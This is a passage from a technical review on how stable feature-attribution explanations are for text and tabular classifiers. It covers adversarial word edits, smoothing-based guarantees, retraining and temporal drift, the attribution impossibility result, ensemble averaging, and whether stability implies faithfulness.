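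Smaller edits seem to change explanations less. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) tested integrated gradients with several kinds of edit. Deleting the least important word substantially changed the explanation for only 7% of the sentences, and a more thorough search for words to delete raised this to 32%. Changing the grammatical form of words had only a slightly larger effect than deletion, while misspellings and synonyms had a larger effect still.

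### When should the explanation change?

An explanation can be right to change even when the prediction stays the same. Suppose a linear classifier adds up a fixed score for each word, with +1.5 for "funny" and "terrific" and +1.0 for "fine" and "amusing". It gives "a funny film with fine acting" and "an amusing film with terrific acting" the same output, +2.5. The exact explanation ranks the word describing the film first in one phrase and the word describing the acting first in the other. An explainer that gave both phrases the same ranking would be more stable but wrong. Yin and colleagues' search would accept this pair because it limits the change in probability, which depends only on the total score.

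The studies differ in how well they controlled for changes in meaning and confidence:

| Study | What had to stay the same | Change in meaning | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Probability, within 0.1 for BERT | Large in some examples, such as "billion" to "trillion" | Small by design, though two published BERT examples have 0.12 and 0.15 |
| Yang and colleagues | Predicted class | Rated 2.7 out of 3 for similarity after one replacement, 2.1 to 2.2 after three (BERT, SST-2) | No limit |
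| Sinha and colleagues | Predicted class and a minimum sentence similarity | Small in the "tedious film" example | Large for DistilBERT, none on average for RoBERTa |
| Ivankay and colleagues | Predicted class | Large in one example, "rumsfeld" to "clinton" | From 0.99 to 0.97 in that example |

In the "clinton" example, which comes from a news report about a Romanian air base, the two explanations had a Pearson correlation of −0.07, but the edited sentence is about a different politician. In an example from Yin and colleagues, changing "general motors" to "comprehensive motors" removed the company's name. The rank correlation fell to 0.317, while the predicted probability did not change. A company's name is a sensible basis for a classifier to separate business news from world news, so removing it should affect the explanation.

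One remedy is to account for the size of the edit. In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) define robustness by both the change in attribution and how noticeable the change in the text is, so a large change in the explanation counts for more if the edit is barely noticeable. They measure the difference between texts in several ways, and their new attack found edits that were more fluent and changed explanations more than those from earlier attacks. But a measure of similarity between texts can't show whether the edit justified a different response from the classifier. Comparing changes in the explanation with changes in the model's internal representations, as *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* proposed, would address that more directly.

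### A guarantee for the selected words

A search can find unstable explanations, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) provides a proof, but for a different property. It treats an explanation as a selection of words, such as the top quarter, and calls it stable if the classifier predicts the same class for the selected words alone and for every larger set that contains them.

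The made-up classifier for "The film is not bad" illustrates the definition. Its output is +1.5 for the whole sentence, −0.5 without "bad" and −3.0 without "not". An explanation that selects only "not", the word with the highest SHAP score, is unstable. Assuming that "The film is" has no effect, the output for "not" alone is negative, and adding "bad" makes it positive. An explanation that selects both words is stable.

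For a text of $n$ words and a selection of $k$, there are $2^{n-k}$ larger sets to check. Xue and colleagues therefore guarantee less: that the prediction stays the same if up to $r$ words join the selection, or if up to $r$ unselected words disappear from the full text. They first replace the classifier with a smoothed version, which averages its outputs over many copies of the text. Each copy keeps a given word with probability $\lambda$ and blanks it out otherwise. Adding one word can affect only the share $\lambda$ of copies that keep it, so no class probability can change by more than $\lambda$. If the most likely class has probability $g_A$ and the second most likely $g_B$, the first can fall by $\lambda$ per added word while the second rises by $\lambda$. The prediction is therefore safe for up to

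$$r = \frac{g_A - g_B}{2\lambda}$$

added words. To guarantee that words can join the selection, the probabilities must come from the selected words alone. For removals, they must come from the full text. With $\lambda = 1/8$ and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, $r$ is 2.4, so the guarantee covers two words. Even with complete certainty it could cover no more than four, and for $\lambda$ above one half it covers none.

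With a smaller $\lambda$, the guarantee covers more words, but the classifier's input contains fewer. At $\lambda = 1/8$, each copy of a 40-word text keeps about five words. Xue and colleagues prepared their models for this by training them on partly blanked inputs. Accuracy still fell as $\lambda$ decreased, though less for RoBERTa on tweets and for an image transformer than for ResNet50, an older type of image network. Smoothing also requires 64 runs of the classifier for each prediction in the standard setting.

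The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier's predictions, not the attribution scores, which could be quite different if someone explained the text again. It also does not cover synonyms, because replacing a word differs from restoring a missing one. The guarantee is also conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for counterexamples on images, predictions often stayed the same after changes to as much as half of the input.

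A researcher could avoid smoothing with a looser, statistical check, by adding randomly chosen words to the selection and counting how often the original classifier's prediction stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, 150 random additions are enough to estimate this proportion to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, whatever the length of the text. This estimate describes typical additions, but it would probably miss a single word like "not" that reverses the prediction in a long text.

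### Retraining on slightly different data

*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) examines how much explanations can change when the training data change. In its example, a bank tells an applicant that a low salary was the main reason for refusing a loan. The applicant earns more and applies again, but the bank has since retrained its model, and now the credit score matters most. The paper derives an upper limit on such changes for explanations that consist of the gradient of the output.

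The derivation has two steps. If the data change from $D_1$ to $D_2$ and the parameters from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, then, apart from a small constant,

$$\|\theta_2-\theta_1\| \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{L_x\, d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_x\big\|\nabla_x f(x;\theta_2)-\nabla_x f(x;\theta_1)\big\| \le L_\Theta\,\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|$$

The distance $d$ pairs each old example with a new one so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. $L_x$ measures how sensitive the first model is to its inputs. The strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small, is $\gamma$. Finally, $L_\Theta$ measures how sensitive the gradients are to the parameters. For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, Meyer and colleagues show that

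$$L_\Theta \le \mathbb{E}\|\theta\| + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(\theta)$$

where $\beta$ is the maximum curvature of the activation function (the nonlinear function that each neuron applies) and $\varphi$ is another measure of the size of the weights. The limit is therefore lower if the data change less, weight decay is stronger or the activation function is smoother. Halving the change in the data lowers the limit on the parameter change by about 30%.

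These are limits rather than predictions, and they rest on two strong assumptions: that the loss is approximately quadratic near the solution, and that training leads to a single best set of parameters for each dataset. Text classifiers violate the second assumption, since different seeds produce equally accurate models with different explanations. Meyer and colleagues intend the formulas only as a guide to which training settings should make explanations more stable.

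In their experiments, those settings did help. One dataset records health and economic figures for countries, and the network predicts whether life expectancy is above the median. They trained it first on data from before 2012 and then on the full dataset, either continuing from the first model or starting again from the same initial weights. The table gives the average distance between the old and new gradients:

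| Activation function and weight decay | Continued training | Training from the start |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, none | 0.201 | 0.295 |
| ReLU, 0.001 | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| ReLU, 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Softplus, smoother version, 0.001 | 0.070 | 0.076 |

ReLU sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner there, which softplus rounds off.

The distance between gradients exaggerates the effect of weight decay, which looks very large by this measure. Strong weight decay makes the weights smaller, which tends to make the gradients smaller too. The distance between gradients then shrinks even if the ranking of the features changes just as much. Measures based on the five most important features avoid this problem. On a dataset of loan applications, weight decay and smoother activation functions also improved agreement on the top five features, so their benefit did not come only from smaller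 gradients.

The explanation method also made a large difference. After Meyer and colleagues added a little noise to the loan data and retrained the network, plain gradients kept an average of 55% of the top five features with the same sign. LIME kept 66%, Kernel SHAP 70% and SmoothGrad 94%. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and longer training of the first model all made the old and new explanations less similar.

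All of these experiments used tables with 6 to 23 numerical features, and the paper leaves other types of data to future work. The results may not apply to text, partly because many transformers already use smooth activation functions and partly because it is unclear how to measure the distance between two collections of documents in a way that fits the formula.

### Explaining texts from a later period

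Language also changes after training has finished. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, trained BERT on texts from one period and explained its predictions for texts from that period and two later ones. They used six datasets of news, fact-checks and reviews. The fact-checking model, for instance, was trained on texts up to May 2019, and its last test set ran from May 2020 to July 2021. Only the test texts changed, so the experiment concerns changes in the input, not in the training data.

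They measured faithfulness, not stability. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the full text, $p(R)$ the probability for the top-scoring words alone, $p(x \setminus R)$ the probability for the text without those words, and $p(0)$ the probability for an empty text. When $p(x)$ is the highest of these, the two measures are

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{p(R)-p(0)}{p(x)-p(0)}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{p(x)-p(x\setminus R)}{p(x)-p(0)}$$

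For example, if the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, both measures are 0.6. Zhao and colleagues averaged each measure over selections of 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and divided the result by the average for random selections. A value below 1 is therefore worse than random.

Faithfulness did not consistently fall with accuracy on later texts, as the researchers had expected it to. Accuracy declined over time on the news dataset and both sets of Amazon reviews. Sufficiency declined with it only for gradient×input on the news, and only for the two attention-based explainers on the Amazon reviews. The most reliable explainer multiplied each attention weight by its gradient. On Yelp reviews, it scored more than twice as high as random selection on both measures in every period. LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP did not beat random selection.

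The words in the explanations changed along with the texts. The most common highlighted words included "web", "site" and "published" in older fact-checks, and "video", "social" and "post" in the latest ones. Since the classifier was the same, these changes reflect how false stories spread in each period. A developer who saw only the two lists might wrongly conclude that the model had changed.

The sufficiency scores may not be trustworthy. Zhao and colleagues trained new classifiers to reproduce the original model's predictions from only the words an explainer had selected. On later Yelp reviews, the new classifiers reproduced the predictions for about 80% of the texts when given words from DeepLIFT, but for only 55% when given words from gradient×input, although DeepLIFT generally had lower sufficiency scores.

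## Why do explanations change when predictions do not, and does averaging help?

Equally accurate classifiers can rely on different words when a text offers several good clues, as Loncour suggested for film reviews. This can happen because training penalizes wrong predictions, regardless of which words a model uses to make correct ones. Averaging over many models makes attribution scores steadier, but the average describes the group, and users often want an explanation of a single model.

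### Two words that always occur together

The smallest case has two words. Let $x_1$ be 1 if "superb" occurs in a review and 0 if it doesn't, let $x_2$ be the same for "gripping", and let a linear classifier output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Suppose that the two words always occur together in the training data, and that the correct output for those reviews is 1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) then all fit the data perfectly. Gradient×input, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and exact SHAP give each word that is present a score equal to its weight:

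| Weights | Output, both words | Output, only "superb" | Score of "superb" | Score of "gripping" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

None of these explanations is wrong. The models do differ in how they treat a review that contains only one of the words, but the training data contain no such review.

In this example, the trained model depends on the seed. The words always appear together, so every training step changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them never changes. Starting weights of (0.3, −0.1) end at (0.7, 0.3), and starting weights of (−0.2, 0.4) end at (0.2, 0.8). Weight decay removes this dependence because it penalizes the sum of squares, which is smallest at (0.5, 0.5) among all the solutions. That may be one reason why weight decay made explanations more stable when Meyer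 and colleagues retrained their networks.

Real words are rarely perfectly correlated, but the problem fades only gradually as the correlation falls. Take two features with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. Starting from the best linear fit, moving an amount $\delta$ of weight from one to the other raises the average squared error by $2(1-\rho)\delta^2$. For $\delta = 0.5$, the error rises by 0.5 if the features are uncorrelated, but by 0.01 if their correlation is 0.98. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes such directions as ridges in the loss, along which importance can move between features while the model's quality stays nearly constant.

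### No ranking can suit every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove a general result about this in *The Attribution Impossibility*. It concerns global importance, meaning the average size of a feature's attribution over many inputs. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the global importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. A user might want a ranking of the features to meet three conditions:

- It matches each model, so $j$ ranks above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
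- It is the same for all the models.
- It has no ties.

If two good models put $j$ and $k$ in opposite orders, no ranking can meet all three conditions. Suppose that $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$ in one model and $\varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$ in the other. Without ties, the ranking has to put one feature first, and it has to be the same for both models. If it puts $j$ first, it disagrees with the scores for $f'$. If it puts $k$ first, it disagrees with the scores for $f$. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give such a pair of models. The paper calls the first condition faithfulness, but it only requires the ranking to agree with the explainer's scores, which may themselves describe the model badly.

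The proof is short because it assumes that good models disagree about which of two features is more important. Whether they do has to be tested, and correlation between the features does not settle it. The paper reports results for 50 gradient-boosted models, which add up many small decision trees, trained on a dataset of breast tumours. Two measures of tumour size, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped at a rate of 48%, close to the maximum of 50%. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 flipped only 2% of the time, because one feature was clearly more important. On a set of Lending Club loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. Flips therefore require features that are both correlated and similarly important. This combination is common. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose less frequent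 order appeared in more than 10% of 20 models.

The proof applies only partly to text. It works for two words in a single review, as long as two models rank them differently, because no step depends on averaging over inputs. But to show that such disagreements must occur, the paper relies on correlated features with fixed positions in a table, and a transformer's tokens have no such positions. The paper therefore presents its DistilBERT result as preliminary evidence, not as an extension of the theorem.

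A second text experiment in the paper comes closer to ordinary attributions. In it, 50 gradient-boosted models classified newsgroup posts by word frequency. The top-scoring word was unstable in 60% of the posts, although only two pairs of words had a flip rate above 10%. The experiment presumably compared those pairs by global importance. If so, the ranking for a whole collection can be stable even when the explanations of individual posts are not. The 60% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state how many of the 50 models had to differ for a post to count as unstable.

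### Same predictions, different gradients

Gradient-based explanations can change for another reason, which does not require redundant words. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. Start with a classifier $H$ that outputs 1 or −1, and any unrelated function $g$ that is continuous, piecewise differentiable and bounded. A new classifier then uses the sign of the score

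$$\hat h(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) - \inf g + c & \text{if } H(x) = 1 \\ g(x) - \sup g - c & \text{if } H(x) = -1 \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is a small positive number. The first line is always positive and the second always negative, so the labels are the same as before. Adding a constant doesn't change a slope, so the gradients are those of $g$. The two pieces still have to meet at the decision boundary, and Black and colleagues achieve this by shrinking the score to zero in a strip along it. The strip can be as narrow as they like, and only there do the gradients differ from those of $g$.

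This construction preserves labels but not scores, so a comparison of predicted probabilities could still reveal that the models differ. With text, even identical scores are not enough. A classifier receives only the embeddings of actual tokens, but a gradient describes what would happen at points between them. For instance, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ both equal 1 if "superb" and "gripping" are present and 0 otherwise, so two classifiers with these formulas would agree on every possible review. Their attributions for a review with both words can still differ:

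| Explainer | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1^2x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| Exact SHAP | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

When SHAP works by removing words, its exact scores can differ between two models only if the models' outputs differ on some fragment of the text. Gradient-based scores can differ even when the outputs match on every fragment.

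The theorem shows only that such pairs of classifiers exist, so Black and colleagues also checked what ordinary training produces. For each of five tabular datasets, they trained 500 networks with different starting weights and another 500 that each had one example missing from the training data. They then compared plain gradients for the same test case between models. For reference, they compared different cases within one model. The average overlap of the five most important features was:

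| Dataset | Same case, different starting weights | Same case, one training example removed | Different cases, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Warfarin (dosage) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Seizure (brain recordings) | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

(The last column comes from the experiment with different starting weights.)

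The clearest example is the seizure networks, which were about 98% accurate. A group of 24 predicted different labels for only 6% of the recordings, yet two networks' explanations of the same recording shared no more top features than one network's explanations of two different recordings. The German Credit result is weaker evidence because, for 57% of the test cases, at least two of the 24 networks predicted different labels. The averages seem to include these explanations of opposite predictions.

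Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* by comparing two models only on inputs for which both predict the same class. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying only one source of randomness in each pool: the starting weights, the order of the data or dropout. Using four explainers, including LRP and integrated gradients, they found that models with similar accuracy could rely on different features. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally led to the lowest overlap between top features, while on images the three sources differed less in their effect.

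Neither study included text data. In fine-tuning, only the head starts from random weights, so dropout and the order of the data may account for more of the variation than in these studies.

### How many models does an average need?

The obvious remedy is to train $M$ models with different seeds and average their attributions:

$$\bar\varphi_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\varphi_j(f_i), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\bar\varphi_j) = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{M}$$

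Here $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the score across individual models. The second formula holds if the training runs are independent. With 25 models, the variance falls to 1/25 and the standard deviation to a fifth.

Whether this is enough to rank two features depends on how far apart they are. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between their long-run average scores, and let $\sigma$ now be the standard deviation of the difference between their scores from model to model. The difference between the two averages is then approximately normal, with a mean of $\Delta$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt M$. The chance that it has the wrong sign is $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For this chance to be at most 5%, $\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma$ has to be at least 1.645, which gives the formula in *The Attribution Impossibility*:

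$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Suppose that "superb" has an average score of 0.30 and "gripping" 0.25, and that the difference varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then $\sigma/\Delta$ is 2, and the formula gives 10.8, so 11 models are enough. The number rises quickly as the gap shrinks:

| Gap $\Delta$ (with $\sigma = 0.10$) | Wrong order in a single model | Models needed |
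|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 16% | 3 |
| 0.05 | 31% | 11 |
| 0.02 | 42% | 68 |
| 0.015 | 44% | 121 |
| 0 | No correct order | No number is enough |

The 5% is the chance that one ensemble contradicts the long-run average. Two separately trained ensembles would contradict each other more often, in about 9.5% of cases.

The paper recommends estimating $\sigma$ and $\Delta$ from a pilot run of five models. This works badly for the pairs that need the largest ensembles. If the true gap is 0.15 standard deviations, the estimate from five models has a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations. If the estimate were one standard error too high, eight models would appear to be enough, when about 120 are needed.

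Interchangeable features should tie, and averaging avoids the impossibility theorem by allowing ties. In practice, two averages are almost never exactly equal, so the researcher needs a rule for declaring a tie. The paper counts two features as tied if their averages differ by less than 1.96 standard errors.

For text classifiers, a rough estimate is possible from the correlations between individual models' explanations. If every two models have a correlation of $r$, the averages of two separate groups of $M$ models have a correlation of

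$$\frac{Mr}{1+(M-1)r}$$

This follows from the variance of a mean explanation and is not in any of these papers. For Bogaert and colleagues' two French news texts, $r$ was 0.15 and 0.39. Raising the correlation to 0.9 would take about 51 models per group for the first text and 14 for the second.

### How much did ensembles improve agreement?

On synthetic tabular data with correlated features, *The Attribution Impossibility* found that averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. Resampling the data used to explain a single model made no difference, because it reduces noise in the explainer but not differences between models.

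The companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), tested a more elaborate method that selects models that use different features. Stability, with 1 as the maximum, rose from 0.339 to 0.925 on the breast tumour data and from 0.840 to 0.964 on a dataset of superconductors, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on California house prices. In a synthetic test with highly correlated features, plain retraining with new seeds was just as stable as this method.

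Some of the most impressive figures need more caution. For the perimeter and area of breast tumours, the flip rate was 45% with both single models and ensembles of ten, 30% with ensembles of 25, and zero with ensembles of 50. But the experiment had only 50 models in total, so every ensemble of 50 contained the same models and the flip rate had to be zero. According to the normal approximation behind the size formula, separately trained ensembles of 50 would still disagree about this pair roughly a quarter of the time. The 30% figure is probably also too low, since two random groups of 25 from a pool of 50 share half their models on average.

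The same problem may affect a simulation of loan refusals. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43% had a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models produced the explanation. After averaging, the main reason was stable for every applicant. But with only 25 models, there was presumably just one average per applicant and no second average to compare it with.

Black and colleagues drew their ensembles from much larger pools of 200 or 500 networks. They report that averaging doubled agreement on key measures, and that agreement kept rising as the ensembles grew to 20 networks. They also tested selective ensembles, which make no prediction when the vote among the networks is too close. This raised agreement further, especially on German Credit, where ensembles of 20 left 16.5% of the cases unclassified. But part of that gain comes from leaving out the cases on which the networks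 disagreed most.

### Does the average explain the model in use?

If half of all training runs give the weights (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), the average attribution is (0.5, 0.5), which is reproducible but describes none of the models. A developer who has deployed the model with weights (0, 1) would wrongly conclude from the average that deleting "superb" halves the score, when the deletion has no effect. Someone debugging this model needs its own attribution, even if few other runs share it.

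The same objection applies when people want to know the reason for a decision. US lenders have to tell refused applicants the principal reasons. *The Attribution Impossibility* suggests averaging over 25 models and, if income and the ratio of debt to income are tied, naming them jointly. The applicant would then get the same answer whichever seed the lender had used. But one model made the decision, and if that model hardly used income, the answer would misrepresent how it decided. The paper partly accepts this point, since for debugging a deployed model it recommends reporting the single model's scores next to the average, with a warning that those scores are unstable.

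A developer can avoid the conflict by deploying the ensemble itself. Gradient×input, integrated gradients and exact SHAP are all linear in the model, so the average of the models' signed attributions equals the attribution for their average score, and is an accurate explanation of the deployed system. This holds only if the system averages the same scores that are being attributed. It does not hold if the models vote, or if the researcher averages absolute values, as the global importance measures do. Signed averages also have a weakness, because a word that raises the score in half the models and lowers it equally in the rest gets zero.

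The other obstacle is the computation required. Averaging over 25 models takes 25 times the training and 25 times the computation for every explanation, which is practical for small classifiers but much less so for large generative models. A developer can reduce this by starting with five models and adding more only for pairs that remain uncertain. *The Attribution Impossibility* estimates that this would take about 12 models on average. Averaging over fine-tuning seeds, even many of them, does not remove the effect of random choices in pretraining.

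Averaging is most justified when the question isn't about a particular model. A researcher who asks which words a CamemBERT classifier tends to use to tell news from opinion wants a description of the training procedure. The average is the right quantity to report for that question, along with the spread around it. The average can also suggest hypotheses about the task, as it did for the features that Bogaert and colleagues added to their logistic regression.

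But an average over training runs shows which words the models learn to use, and these may differ from the words that are informative in the data. If "superb" and "gripping" were equally informative but every run learned to use "superb", the average score of "gripping" would be close to zero however many models were averaged. To find out that "gripping" is informative, the researcher would have to remove "superb" from the training data and retrain the classifier.

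## Is a stable explanation more likely to be right?

An attribution method that always assigns all the importance to the first word of a text is perfectly stable, but its output doesn't depend on the model. Stability alone therefore cannot show that an explanation is faithful, and it can even count against the explanation if the model has changed.

Some common explainers come close to this extreme. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, fine-tuned ModernBERT, a successor to BERT, on sequences of 20 full stops and commas. The labels were random, so neither position nor punctuation could predict the class, yet vanilla gradients gave the first position much higher scores. Integrated gradients spread its top scores more evenly across positions but scored full stops higher than commas. The bias may be weaker when there is something useful to learn. In both this task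 and one with real sentences, the explainer that disagreed most with the others was the most biased.

Larger models show a similar pattern. *ICE* (2026) tested explanations of seven generative models, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral, by deleting words from English texts. The win rate, the paper's measure of faithfulness, was below 50% in 18 of 56 settings. Most of these cases involved gradient-based explanations, which gave the highest scores to function words at the beginning of the sentence.

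### Must equivalent models have the same explanation?

Anyone who treats instability as a flaw in the explainer needs grounds for thinking that the model's reasoning stayed the same. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for every input, and they require an explainer to give such networks identical attributions, a requirement called implementation invariance. They argue that an attribution assigns credit for the output to the input features, so the network's internal construction should not matter. A network with more parameters than it needs could learn the same function with different parameter values, depending on its starting weights, and they consider it undesirable for attributions to differ for that reason.

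Gradients meet this requirement because, by the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to the input is the same whatever intermediate steps the computation takes. LRP and DeepLIFT replace derivatives with ratios of larger changes. The chain rule doesn't generally hold for these ratios, so the two methods' scores can depend on details such as the order of multiplication.

Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, reject the requirement that models with the same outputs should have the same explanation, because such models can reason differently. Their counterexample is sorting algorithms. One program might sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours, and another by splitting it and merging the sorted halves. Both return the same list, but a description of how one works would be wrong for the other.

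The dispute is largely about what an attribution describes. Functionally equivalent models should get the same score for "superb" if the score only has to describe how the output depends on that word, but they may need different scores if it has to describe their internal steps. However, one number per word can convey very little about those steps.

For text, the requirement also depends on what counts as an input. The made-up classifiers $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ give the same output for every possible review but differ at points between real embeddings. Sundararajan and colleagues' definition includes those points, so it treats the two as different functions. For a user who can only enter real words, they are the same classifier, even though their integrated gradients differ.

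Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind the usual tests of faithfulness and leave open whether they are valid:

| Assumption | Test that relies on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | Comparing explanations between models | Different algorithms can produce the same output |
| On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar | Replacing words with synonyms | A small edit can make the model use other words |
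| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent | Removing the top-scoring words | "Not" and "bad" have a joint effect |

To illustrate how the second assumption could fail, Lyu and colleagues imagine two photographs of a cat that differ only in the length of its fur. A model could recognize the cat by its body in one and by its ears in the other, with similar confidence.

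Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, found real cases of this kind in text. They trained a model in two parts. One part selected about 20% of the words in a film review, and the other classified the review from those words alone, so they could see which words reached the classifier without using an explainer. They then searched for synonyms that changed the selection but not the predicted class. By replacing 10% of the words, they could make the model use none of the same words for 31.8% of the SST-2 texts, and by replacing 20%, for 50.5%. They counted a synonym as the same word as the original.

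For comparison, two random selections of four words from a 19-word sentence share no words 35% of the time. The search could therefore make the selections about as different as random ones, although ordinary rewording would probably change them less. The selecting part also reads the whole sentence, so its choice of words may itself convey information to the classifier.

Despite such results, the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes higher consistency under word substitutions as a sign of greater faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues advise against using consistency that way, though they think users may need stable explanations, because ones that change unpredictably are hard to understand.

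Comparisons between training runs are even further from functional equivalence. Two classifiers with an accuracy of 95% can disagree on up to 10% of texts if they make different mistakes. Restricting the comparison to texts on which they agree doesn't solve this, because models that give a sentence the same label may still respond differently to other versions of it. Exact SHAP scores, for example, depend on a model's outputs for every subset of the sentence's words. Different explanations from equally accurate models therefore don't prove that the explainer is wrong, even if we accept implementation invariance.

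### Comparing explanations with internal activations

A better test would ask whether explanations change when the model's computation changes and stay similar when it doesn't. Atanasova and colleagues proposed such a test in 2020 and called it Rationale Consistency. For each text $x_i$, they measure how far apart two models' internal activations are, averaged over layers and neurons, and how far apart their attributions are. They then compute Spearman's correlation between the two distances:

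$$\mathrm{RC} = \rho\Big(D_{\text{activations}}(x_i),\ D_{\text{attributions}}(x_i)\Big), \qquad i = 1, \dots, N$$

The correlation is high if the texts that two models process most differently are also the texts whose explanations differ most. An explainer that always gives the same explanation gets no credit, because the distances between its explanations are all zero and the correlation is undefined. An explainer whose explanations change at random should score about zero.

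The companion measure, Dataset Consistency, keeps the model fixed and uses the same two distances to compare pairs of texts. Atanasova and colleagues used the 2,000 pairs with the most words in common and 2,000 random pairs from the rest of each dataset.

They applied both measures to BERT, an LSTM and a CNN, a network that scans the text in short windows. The tasks were to decide how two sentences are logically related (e-SNLI) and to classify the sentiment of film reviews and tweets. For BERT, the scores were:

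| Explainer | Rationale: e-SNLI | Rationale: reviews | Rationale: tweets | Dataset: e-SNLI | Dataset: reviews | Dataset: tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Vanilla gradients | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Gradient×input | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
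| Random scores | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

No explainer was best in every case. Gradient×input, which Dhayalkar used for his drift curves, scored close to zero on Rationale Consistency for tweets and below zero for e-SNLI. On both datasets, larger changes in its scores did not accompany larger changes in the model's activations. For BERT, only LIME beat random scores on Dataset Consistency for all three datasets.

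Rationale Consistency was higher for the CNN, where LIME scored 0.79 on e-SNLI and 0.73 on tweets. LIME scored 0.58 on film reviews, but random scores reached 0.43, so something other than the content of the explanations must link the two distances there. One possibility is text length, which could affect both.

Atanasova and colleagues also included untrained models in the comparisons so that some pairs would reason very differently, but this makes the scores harder to apply to ordinary training runs. The published p-values suggest that each correlation combines about nine pairs of models per text. If so, an explainer could score well just by giving very different explanations for trained and untrained models, even if it missed the differences between two trained ones. Repeating the test with only trained models would show whether this happens. The same calculation would also work for two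 checkpoints, using the probe set as the texts.

Averaged activations are a crude summary of a computation because they don't show where in the network two models differ. Dataset Consistency is also flawed because it subtracts the scores of two different texts, and so compares words that only share a position.

### Do stable explainers pass other tests?

Yin and colleagues treat stability as one aspect of faithfulness. They introduced it to complement tests that remove words, because removing words leaves fragments unlike anything in the training data. They also measured sensitivity, which they define as the smallest amount of noise that changes the prediction when added to the embeddings of the top-scoring words. A smaller amount is better because it suggests that those words matter more to the model.

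Different explainers did best on different tests. With BERT, LIME scored highest on comprehensiveness for all three datasets, meaning that removing its top words caused the largest drop in the predicted class's score. But it was the least stable explainer on two of those datasets.

The published scores can also show whether stable explainers generally did better. The table gives the rank correlation between stability and comprehensiveness across explainers, a calculation that is not in the paper:

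| Explainers compared | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all eight | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| BERT, without LIME | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| BiLSTM, the same seven | −0.29 | −0.13 | −0.40 |

For BERT, the correlation between an explainer's stability and how well it identifies the words whose removal matters is weak when LIME is included and stronger when it is left out. This difference matters because LIME's low stability may be partly sampling noise. But for the BiLSTM, the more stable explainers tended to do slightly worse. These correlations are uncertain because there are only seven or eight explainers, some of them close variants of one another. They are not a good reason to choose a stable explainer in the hope that it will also be better at identifying those words.

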